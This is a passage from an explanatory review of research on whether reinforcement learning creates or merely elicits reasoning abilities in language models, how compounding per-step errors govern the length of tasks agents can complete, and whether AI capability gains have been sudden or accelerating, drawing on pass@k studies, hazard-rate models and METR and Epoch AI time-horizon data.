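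*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared which questions the ProRL models and their starting model could solve. Four of its authors had also worked on ProRL. The starting and trained models got the same number of attempts at each question, from about a thousand to 16,384 depending on the test. Of 3,404 questions, the starting model and the second ProRL model both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. The trained model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175.

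Some of those 48 gains and 175 losses must be due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in $n$ attempts on average, only about 63% of runs of $n$ attempts will include a solution, so two runs of the same model would disagree about that problem nearly half the time. But chance alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, and here there are 3.6 times as many losses. A bigger worry with this many attempts is that lucky guesses can count as solutions, because only the final answer is checked. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts, the starting model beat an earlier ProRL model by 93.3% to 83.3%, a difference of three problems, but random guessing would beat both. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false positives matter when a model gets so many attempts.

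The results on logic puzzles, where the ProRL team had reported its clearest gains, are mixed. On one graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on single attempts, against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% against the starting model's 4% on single attempts, but 30% against 40% with 1,024 attempts. On three other tasks (a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, a box-moving puzzle and a second form of graph colouring), ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. These three results are the study's best evidence that reinforcement learning alone can enable a model to solve new problems.

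Fine-tuning on solutions from another source appears to widen the range of problems a model can solve more reliably than reinforcement learning does. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same dataset with each method. Fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning reduced that number on four of the six, although it often did better when the model had only a few attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the same contrast. A model that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

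*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. It started from the problem that a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a success. The hardest problems therefore contribute least to training, even though they could extend the range of problems the model can solve.

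Their method runs in three rounds. In each, the researchers sample the model up to 256 times on every training problem to find those it can barely solve or just fails to solve. A teacher model writes careful solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the researchers fine-tune the model on them. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The five starting models had left a combined total of 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts. After training with the method, the models could solve 226 of these, but they could no longer solve 38 others that they had solved before.

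However, the starting scores are suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, on single attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.0% for the pretraining-only version of that model. After all three rounds, Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B reached a pass@256 of 50.0% on AIME 2024 and 33.3% on AIME 2025, while Zhang and colleagues' pretraining-only version reached 68.3% on the AIME problems of 2022 to 2025. The two studies used different settings, but gaps this large suggest that Cai and colleagues' set-up hid much of what their starting models could do. Some of the apparent expansion may therefore be recovery from a poor set-up, much like the gains from replacing an unsuitable scaffold.

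### Reasoning without the training

If the base model already contains the good solutions, better sampling might find them without any training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They reasoned that reinforcement learning seems to concentrate a model on answers that were already likely. To imitate this, they drew answers from a "power distribution", in which an answer $y$ to a question $x$ has probability proportional to $p(y \mid x)^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

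This differs from the common practice of lowering a model's temperature, which makes it choose its most likely next token more often. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that low temperature sharpens each token choice separately, while the power distribution sharpens whole answers. Suppose a model opens with "First" 60% of the time and then splits evenly among three continuations, giving each full answer a probability of 20%. The other 40% of the time, it opens with "Note" and always continues in the same way. Raising the probability of each token choice to the fourth power, then rescaling, makes the model open with "First" 84% of the time. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole answers makes it open with "Note" 84% of the time, because the single answer that starts with "Note" is the most likely one.

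No one can compute the power distribution exactly for long texts, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and keeping or rejecting each change according to the probability the base model assigns to the result. They report single-attempt results comparable to, and sometimes better than, those from reinforcement learning. A later method, *Power-SMC* (2026), reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

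The result has not held up well on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran Karan and Du's method on three base models and compared it with their own reinforcement learning. On MATH500, the method recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, it did no better overall than choosing the most likely token at each step. The most probable answer seems to be correct less often as problems get harder.

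Zhang and colleagues then examined what the training had changed. Using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and its trained version, they altered the base model's writing in various ways as it worked through 120 AIME problems.

| Change to the base model's writing | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Force "Wait" at fixed points | 4.5% |
| Force "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| Take the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differ | 18.4% |
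| Use the trained model throughout | 19.3% |

The base and trained models' top choices for the next token differed at only about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choice at those positions recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, and a single opening word recovered about a third of it. The trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per answer before checking something, but forcing the base model to write it by a fixed rule cut its accuracy by more than half. At the wrong moment, the word could disrupt reasoning that was going well.

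In a 2025 study that Zhang and colleagues cite, Venhoff and colleagues reached the compatible conclusion that reasoning models mainly learn when to use ways of reasoning, such as backtracking, that base models already have. Researchers can test such a claim by steering, for example, which means nudging a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its weights.

The 4% figure understates the contribution of training. The mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each contained about 250 tokens chosen by the trained model, and the early ones changed everything that followed. The base model could do nearly all of the writing, but the judgement about where to change direction came from the trained model. The experiment shows that training made a small number of decisive changes, but it can't show that the base model already had that judgement.

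The same experiment suggests that the loss of range at high $k$ is avoidable. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, while the mixture solved 67.5%. Only its lead over the trained model was statistically significant. The mixture ran both models for every token, so each attempt took more compute.

### Reweighting and why it can look sudden

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "ability". *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes to settle it by looking at a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours the model can practically produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours already in this set more frequent, and as creation if it enlarges the set.

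| Regime | Where the base model stands | What progress requires |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | It produces the behaviour readily, and the training examples cover it | Making the behaviour dependable |
| Tail reweighting | It produces the behaviour rarely, but often enough to show up in many samples | Selecting the rare successes and making them common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | It would have to pass through a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes | Changing how attempts arise, for example through search, tools or rewards for partial progress |
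| Unsupported | It does not produce the behaviour at all | New information, more pretraining or a different model |

Under this scheme, both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning can count as elicitation or creation. Most of the gains that Yue and colleagues measured are tail reweighting, as is the gain on the graph-colouring task, where the starting model eventually reached 100%. The three puzzles on which ProRL kept its lead may involve barrier-crossing. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions adds new information, but when it takes only a few dozen examples, as in the curriculum study, it also counts as light training that reveals a latent capability. None of these comparisons used a base model larger than 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the size of DeepSeek's, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

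Li and Liu also give a formula for reweighting. Let $p_0(y \mid x)$ be the base model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, $R(x,y)$ the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. The distribution that best balances reward against penalty is

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For two rival answers $a$ and $b$, this gives

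$$\ln \frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)} = \ln \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the base model uses a careful method $a$ once for every 1,000 times it uses a careless method $b$. The first term on the right is then $-\ln 1000 \approx -6.9$, so the careful method becomes the more common of the two once the reward gap divided by $\beta$ exceeds 6.9. The table shows how often the model would choose the careful method over the careless one.

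| Reward gap divided by $\beta$ | Share of the careful method |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 6.9 | 50% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 10 | 96% |

If training raises the log-odds of using the careful method by 1 every thousand steps, the method's frequency rises from 0.1% to 5% in the first 4,000 steps and to 96% in the next 6,000. An evaluator who tested single attempts would see almost nothing for a long time and then a rapid rise, even though the log-odds rose at a constant rate. An evaluator who drew 1,000 samples before training would have a 63% chance of seeing the method at least once. Large-sample tests can therefore reveal an ability before it becomes common.

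The formula describes only the end point of training, so the steady climb in this example is an assumption. Li and Liu caution against treating every jump as a shift of this kind. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, and Guo and colleagues attribute both jumps to the doubling of the maximum answer length at that step.

In practice, the penalty may matter less than the number of samples. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001, so a reward gap of 1 divided by $\beta$ is 1,000. That is far above the 6.9 needed to overcome odds of 1,000 to 1, and in theory it is enough to make even astronomically rare correct answers dominate. But training can only reinforce answers that the model writes, and it wrote 16 per question. So a rare method can become common only if it turns up during training, perhaps first on an easier problem.

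### How many attempts, and who checks them?

A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost every possible string of tokens. If any probability above zero counted as an ability, every base model could already write every proof, and the claim that training only uncovers old abilities would be trivially true. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution if $k$, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. They base their argument on 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is practical to run.

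Wu and colleagues include the sampling budget in their definition of accessibility. They call a question accessible to a model if the chance of a verified success exceeds a stated threshold, under stated sampling settings and with a stated checker. The choice of threshold can determine whether training appears to create an ability or elicit an existing one. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.2% to 2%. With 256 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 40% to 99%, and a researcher may well conclude that the ability is new. With 4,096 attempts, the untrained model would almost certainly have succeeded too, so the same training would count as elicitation. Failing all 256 attempts also doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. Cai and colleagues calculate that it only puts the success rate below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence.

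Being able to check answers matters as much as the number of attempts. A programmer with good tests can use a model that succeeds 1% of the time, though each success will take about 100 attempts. Someone who asks that model an open question 256 times, with no way to check the answers, would get two or three right answers but couldn't tell which they were. For that person, the base model does not have the ability in any useful sense, and training that raises the success rate to 80% provides it.

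Pretrained models can do some of the checking themselves. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether statements or solutions were correct. Simple prompting often gave results no better than chance. The researchers then used a program to search for a set of labels in which the model could infer each label from the others. The labels also had to follow simple rules of logic, such as that two different answers to a sum cannot both be right. After fine-tuning on these labels, the model judged mathematical solutions and common misconceptions as accurately as a model trained on the correct labels.

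This is an unusually clear case of elicitation, because the researchers provided no correct answers. But when Wen and colleagues secretly defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing pointed the model to that rule. The mathematics test used school-level problems, so it doesn't show how well a model could pick out the rare correct answer to a question at the edge of its ability.

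Many tasks also allow only one attempt. An agent can't send a customer 256 versions of an email and keep the one that worked, or delete a database and then try a safer command. Its success rate on the first try determines what it can do in such settings, and reinforcement learning improves that figure most.

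## Why can a small gain in reliability bring a large gain in agency?

An agent that gets only one attempt has to get every essential step right, and a long task has many of them. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

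$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 61% |

When errors are rare, $H$ is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles $H$. Between the first row and the last, single-step tests would show a gain of less than one percentage point, but on 500-step tasks the agent would go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. A better prompt or scaffold that removes a few errors per thousand steps could therefore bring a large gain in agency.

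The formula also explains how task lengths can keep doubling while progress on short tests seems to stall. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. Starting from 99% accuracy, doubling the task length takes a gain of half a percentage point, and doubling it again takes a further quarter of a point.

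### Training single steps and testing chains

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested the formula by training models on single steps and then giving them chains of steps. They used software called Algebrarium to invent four algebraic systems, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. In one, based on the Enigma cipher machine, a state is three letters, and combining two states adds the letters in each position, wrapping from Z to A. The other three use coded movements along a line, knitting instructions that can cancel each other out, and turns of a Rubik's cube.

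The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had at most 12 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues gave them 100 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on 12,800 single operations, then tested them on 800 problems that chained two to five operations. They also posed each operation in a chain as a separate question and supplied the correct intermediate result. This let them compare the success rate on the whole chain with the product of the success rates on its steps.

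The correlation between the two was between 0.69 and 0.96, and accuracy fell roughly as $p^n$ as the chains got longer. Of the problems that the untrained models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became reliably solvable after training. Wang and colleagues defined this as a success rate of at least 12.5%, but the average on these newly solvable problems was about 60%, although the training included no chains.

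Wang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes $0.7^5 \approx 0.168$, about 70 times higher. A model that solves the problem 0.24% of the time has a 73% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row. Wang and colleagues therefore call the result a new ability, although more attempts would probably have revealed it before training.

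The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered, though they improved most on those they had been bad at. Qwen models declined much less. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for the highest average reward can sacrifice a minority of skills. This matters in a chain of operations, because one unreliable operation can make the model fail any problem that needs it.

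The experiment is good evidence that better steps can produce better chains, but a high correlation doesn't show that errors are independent. The chains were also short, and rewards started near zero, so some of the gain may have come from learning an unfamiliar notation.

### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested much longer chains. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was in execution.

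All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best Qwen or Gemma model, which has 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fall that far. The models' accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, which the formula does not allow for.

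To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn even when the record was entirely correct, so length alone did some harm. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly tends to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct record well but still became less accurate when it contained errors. Errors in the record did not have this effect on Qwen models trained to reason, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

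Written reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. Its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, Claude Sonnet 4's result implies 99.95% accuracy per step and GPT-5's implies 99.99%, so a gain of 0.04 percentage points accounts for a fivefold increase in length. These accuracies are only illustrative, since a model could add the numbers in groups instead of one after another.

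### A constant chance of failure per minute

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with the minutes a skilled human would need, and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of them. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics from which Ord took the idea, calls this a constant hazard rate. An agent with time horizon $H$ then completes a task of length $t$ with probability

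$$S(t) = 2^{-t/H}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord compared this curve with METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. It fitted about as well overall as METR's own S-shaped curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two, but it was less accurate at high reliability. Under the formula, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25%. Across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which is a ratio of 17% to 25%.

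The fit to human results was worse. People succeeded on about half of tasks lasting 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate predicts 0.4% at 12 hours, yet they still succeeded on more than 20%. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, because it halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a new analysis of METR's data. That analysis used the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter $k$:

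$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/H)^k}$$

With $k = 1$, the hazard rate is constant. With $k$ below 1, it appears to fall as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With $k = 0.37$, the predicted human success rate at 12 hours is 22%, close to the measured rate.

However, the same curve can appear if no agent becomes less likely to fail at each step as a task goes on. Suppose agents are 99% reliable per step on half of all tasks and 99.9% reliable on the other half. Their average success rate is 39% at 300 steps and 28% at 600, whereas a single constant hazard rate that gave 39% at 300 steps would give 16% at 600. The curve flattens because the easier tasks make up a growing share of the successes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR-style curves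 cannot be used to distinguish this mixture from a falling hazard rate, or even from a rising one.

Zhao also showed that a step can become harder just because it belongs to a longer task. Qwen3-8B had to work through a chain of small calculations that was either 24 or 48 steps long, and the first 24 steps were the same in both versions. It got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Further tests traced most of the drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

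### When one hard idea decides the result

Some tasks depend more on one insight, such as the right approach to a proof, than on many small steps. If an agent finds the idea with probability $q$ and then has to carry out $n$ steps that each succeed with probability $p$, its chance of success is $q\,p^n$. With $q = 0.3$, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate on a 500-step task from 0.2% to 18%. But even perfect execution can't raise it above 30%, so the agent can't reach a 50% success rate however short the task is.

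Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, proposes that the hardest part of a task might explain METR's data about as well as the number of parts. Imagine that each of a task's $n_T$ parts has a random difficulty, and that a model's skill equals the highest of $n_M$ draws from the same distribution. The model succeeds if its skill exceeds the difficulty of the hardest part. Each of the $n_M + n_T$ draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is

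$$\frac{n_M}{n_M + n_T}$$

Longer tasks are harder here because they are more likely to contain one very difficult part. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a one-hour time horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| Hardest part | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |

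The hardest-part curve comes closest to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured ratio, but one model's noisy result isn't enough to determine which curve is right. The curves differ most at 99% reliability, where data are weakest. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, which is more than its whole task collection.

The size of any sudden gain depends on this distinction. If an agent fails because mistakes accumulate over many small steps, making each step slightly more reliable lets it complete much longer tasks, but cutting careless mistakes achieves little if the agent is limited by the hardest part. A task's length can also be a poor guide to either kind of difficulty. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, 44% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were hard for agents, largely because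 they required reading and operating a screen.

### Repairing mistakes and repeating them

The basic formula treats every error as fatal, but agents can often notice and undo a mistake. If an agent makes an error on a share $\varepsilon$ of its steps and repairs a share $r$ of those errors, only $\varepsilon(1-r)$ of its steps do lasting damage. Repairing 90% of errors therefore extends the horizon as much as making 90% fewer errors. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* argues that the horizon is still finite if the rate of unrecoverable errors is above zero.

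Errors can also cause further errors. Suppose each one has a chance $c$ of causing another, which the agent then has to repair as well. For small error rates, the horizon becomes

$$H \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon} \times \frac{1 - rc}{1 - r}$$

| Errors repaired ($r$) | Chance of causing another ($c$) | Horizon at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% or 50% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 0% | 138 steps |
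| 90% | 0% | 693 steps |
| 90% | 30% | 506 steps |
| 90% | 50% | 381 steps |

If an agent doesn't repair its errors, the first one ruins the task, so it makes no difference whether errors spread. The better an agent is at repairing errors, the more it loses when they spread.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents repaired their own errors, using 1,259 recorded runs that contained 1,403 errors. Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. In the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 1.9 errors per run and repaired 46% of them. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 1.0 errors per run and repaired 66%, so it left about a third as many errors unrepaired per run. Small models recover less often. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of its faulty steps.

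Repairing only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none. This fits the idea that one remaining error is enough to ruin a task, although errors are probably also easier to repair in easier tasks. Some errors are harmless, since agents completed some tasks without repairing any.

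Agents seem to need outside feedback to correct their errors reliably. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that when models review their own reasoning without such feedback, they do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a much more accurate model corrected 16.7%. The more accurate model's errors may have been harder to spot.

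Earlier mistakes did not harm the Qwen models trained to reason in Sinha and colleagues' test, but failed attempts can still mislead reasoning models on other tasks. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models with failed attempts in their prompts. Their accuracy fell, though less for frontier models, and their new answers resembled the failed ones. Labelling the failed attempts as wrong did not solve the problem.

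### What planning, checking and memory add

Planning can shorten a task or divide it into safer pieces. At 99% reliability per step, cutting a plan from 200 steps to 100 raises the chance of success from 13% to 37%. When Zhao posed steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. But someone has to supply or verify that value. Plans also have to allocate time and computing power. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, an essay drawing on experience at METR, notes that models often persist with a failing approach instead of changing strategy.

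Checking every step can have a much larger effect. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model produced one move, and the system sampled moves until one option led every other by $k$ votes. If a single vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the right move wins is

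$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At $p = 0.99$, increasing the lead from three votes to four raises the chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error from 34% to 99%. The system completed more than a million steps without a mistake, using fairly small models that had no special training in reasoning.

Such voting works only if the right move is the most likely one and the votes don't share a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues also defined the steps in advance, which nobody can do for an open-ended research project. Voting on whole answers is much weaker, since a long answer is wrong if any step in it is wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the length of task that models could complete.

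Memory stops an agent from repeating its mistakes if it keeps the right things. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models that had just seen a tool call fail repeated the exact call in 19% of cases. Deleting the failure from the record didn't help, because it restored the prompt that had led to the failed call. Deletion can also hide real damage, such as a file the agent has already overwritten, and *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) warns against erasing the record of an error without repairing the damage. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns both the record and the environment to an earlier checkpoint but lets the agent keep information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks.

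Stored lessons can also help agents in later runs. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents that had corrected a mistake and saved a lesson succeeded again in 76.9% of cases when they repeated the same task, compared with 52.4% for agents that had merely retried until they succeeded.

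## Have the gains in reasoning and agency been sudden?

Because errors compound over a long task, a small gain in an agent's accuracy on single steps can let it complete tasks several times longer. Sudden gains in agency are therefore possible. Whether they have happened depends on how scores have changed over time, and people use "sudden" for three quite different patterns.

### Jumps, faster trends and thresholds

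In a jump, scores rise all at once and then continue at the old pace, while in a faster trend each month brings more progress than before, without a sudden rise on any one day. People can also notice a change when an unchanged trend crosses a threshold they care about, such as the point at which an agent's work is good enough to use.

Suppose a model's time horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months. The table compares that steady trend with a fourfold jump and with doubling every three and a half months.

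| Months passed | Steady trend | Jump, then the old pace | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 21 | 8 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours |

After 14 months, the jump and the faster trend produce the same horizon, so a single measurement at that point couldn't distinguish them. After the jump, the model stays 14 months ahead of the steady trend, while the lead from a faster trend keeps growing.

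Even the steady trend can feel abrupt to someone who cares about one kind of task. On METR's S-shaped curve, with a steepness of 1, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 12% of eight-hour tasks and a model with a 32-hour horizon completes 88%. On the steady trend, that increase takes 28 months. An employer who tried agents on day-long jobs only at the start and end of that period would see them go from failing most of the jobs to completing most of them.

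A capability overhang most directly predicts that scores will jump once somebody finds the right method, then go back to improving at the old pace. A lasting faster trend needs a continuing supply of inputs such as computing power or new ideas. A threshold crossing can happen without an overhang.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

An older argument about sudden gains concerned model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, GPT-3 models got almost no arithmetic problems right until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when accuracy rose steeply.

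Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates the jump. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right, so errors compound over the tokens of an answer as they do over the steps of a task. The chance of a correct ten-token answer is 0.1% if each token is right half the time, 11% at 80% accuracy per token and 60% at 95%. A steady rise in accuracy per token therefore leaves the test score nearly flat for a long stretch, then raises it steeply. When they instead measured how far each of GPT-3's answers was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on one large benchmark appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics.

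Both positions are partly right. A steep curve on an all-or-nothing test doesn't show that anything changed abruptly inside the model, and a finer measure can give early warning. But a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to users, and forecasters have to know in advance which finer measure to watch. Both sides also compared models of different sizes, so their results can't settle whether new methods have made progress jump or accelerate over time.

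### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The most careful test of that is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It uses four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

To build the mathematics index, Epoch AI needed a way to compare models that had taken different tests. It assumed that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability

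$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ the question's difficulty and $a_j$ how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the results together gives each model a single ability score.

The researchers then fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a straight line. The second used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which allows for both a jump and a change of slope. The third was a line with at most one bend. The other five steepen over time at different rates, and the most extreme is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. On the time-horizon measure, a straight line means a constant doubling time because the data are logarithms.

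A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on models released over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a busier release schedule can look like faster progress. Finally, they checked whether dropping individual results would change the curves' ranking.

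The pair of lines fit best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning training. But several of the steepening curves fit nearly as well, so the evidence is much stronger for an acceleration than for any particular shape.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions, so the index may miss gains that appear elsewhere. It also covers only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily miss a change of pace. Epoch AI cautions that the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress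 may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

The jump is consistent with reasoning training having released abilities that base models already had. The steeper slope afterwards is harder to explain that way, since those latent abilities would eventually run out. Developers also began spending more on reinforcement learning and inference during the same months, and the test can't separate these causes. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data from early 2026, predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending and can no longer grow so quickly.

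### METR's update of November 2026

That slowdown had not appeared by 20 November 2026, when METR published new results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. They had added much longer tasks to METR's collection because the best models were solving most of the old ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had attempted the same tasks.

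Earlier estimates suggest the pace rose in stages. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) gives doubling times for several periods, which the table shows as yearly growth.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

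The periods overlap and METR changed its tasks over time, so the differences between rows are approximate. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Developers made that increase and also completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Progress sped up somewhat, but there was no very large jump.

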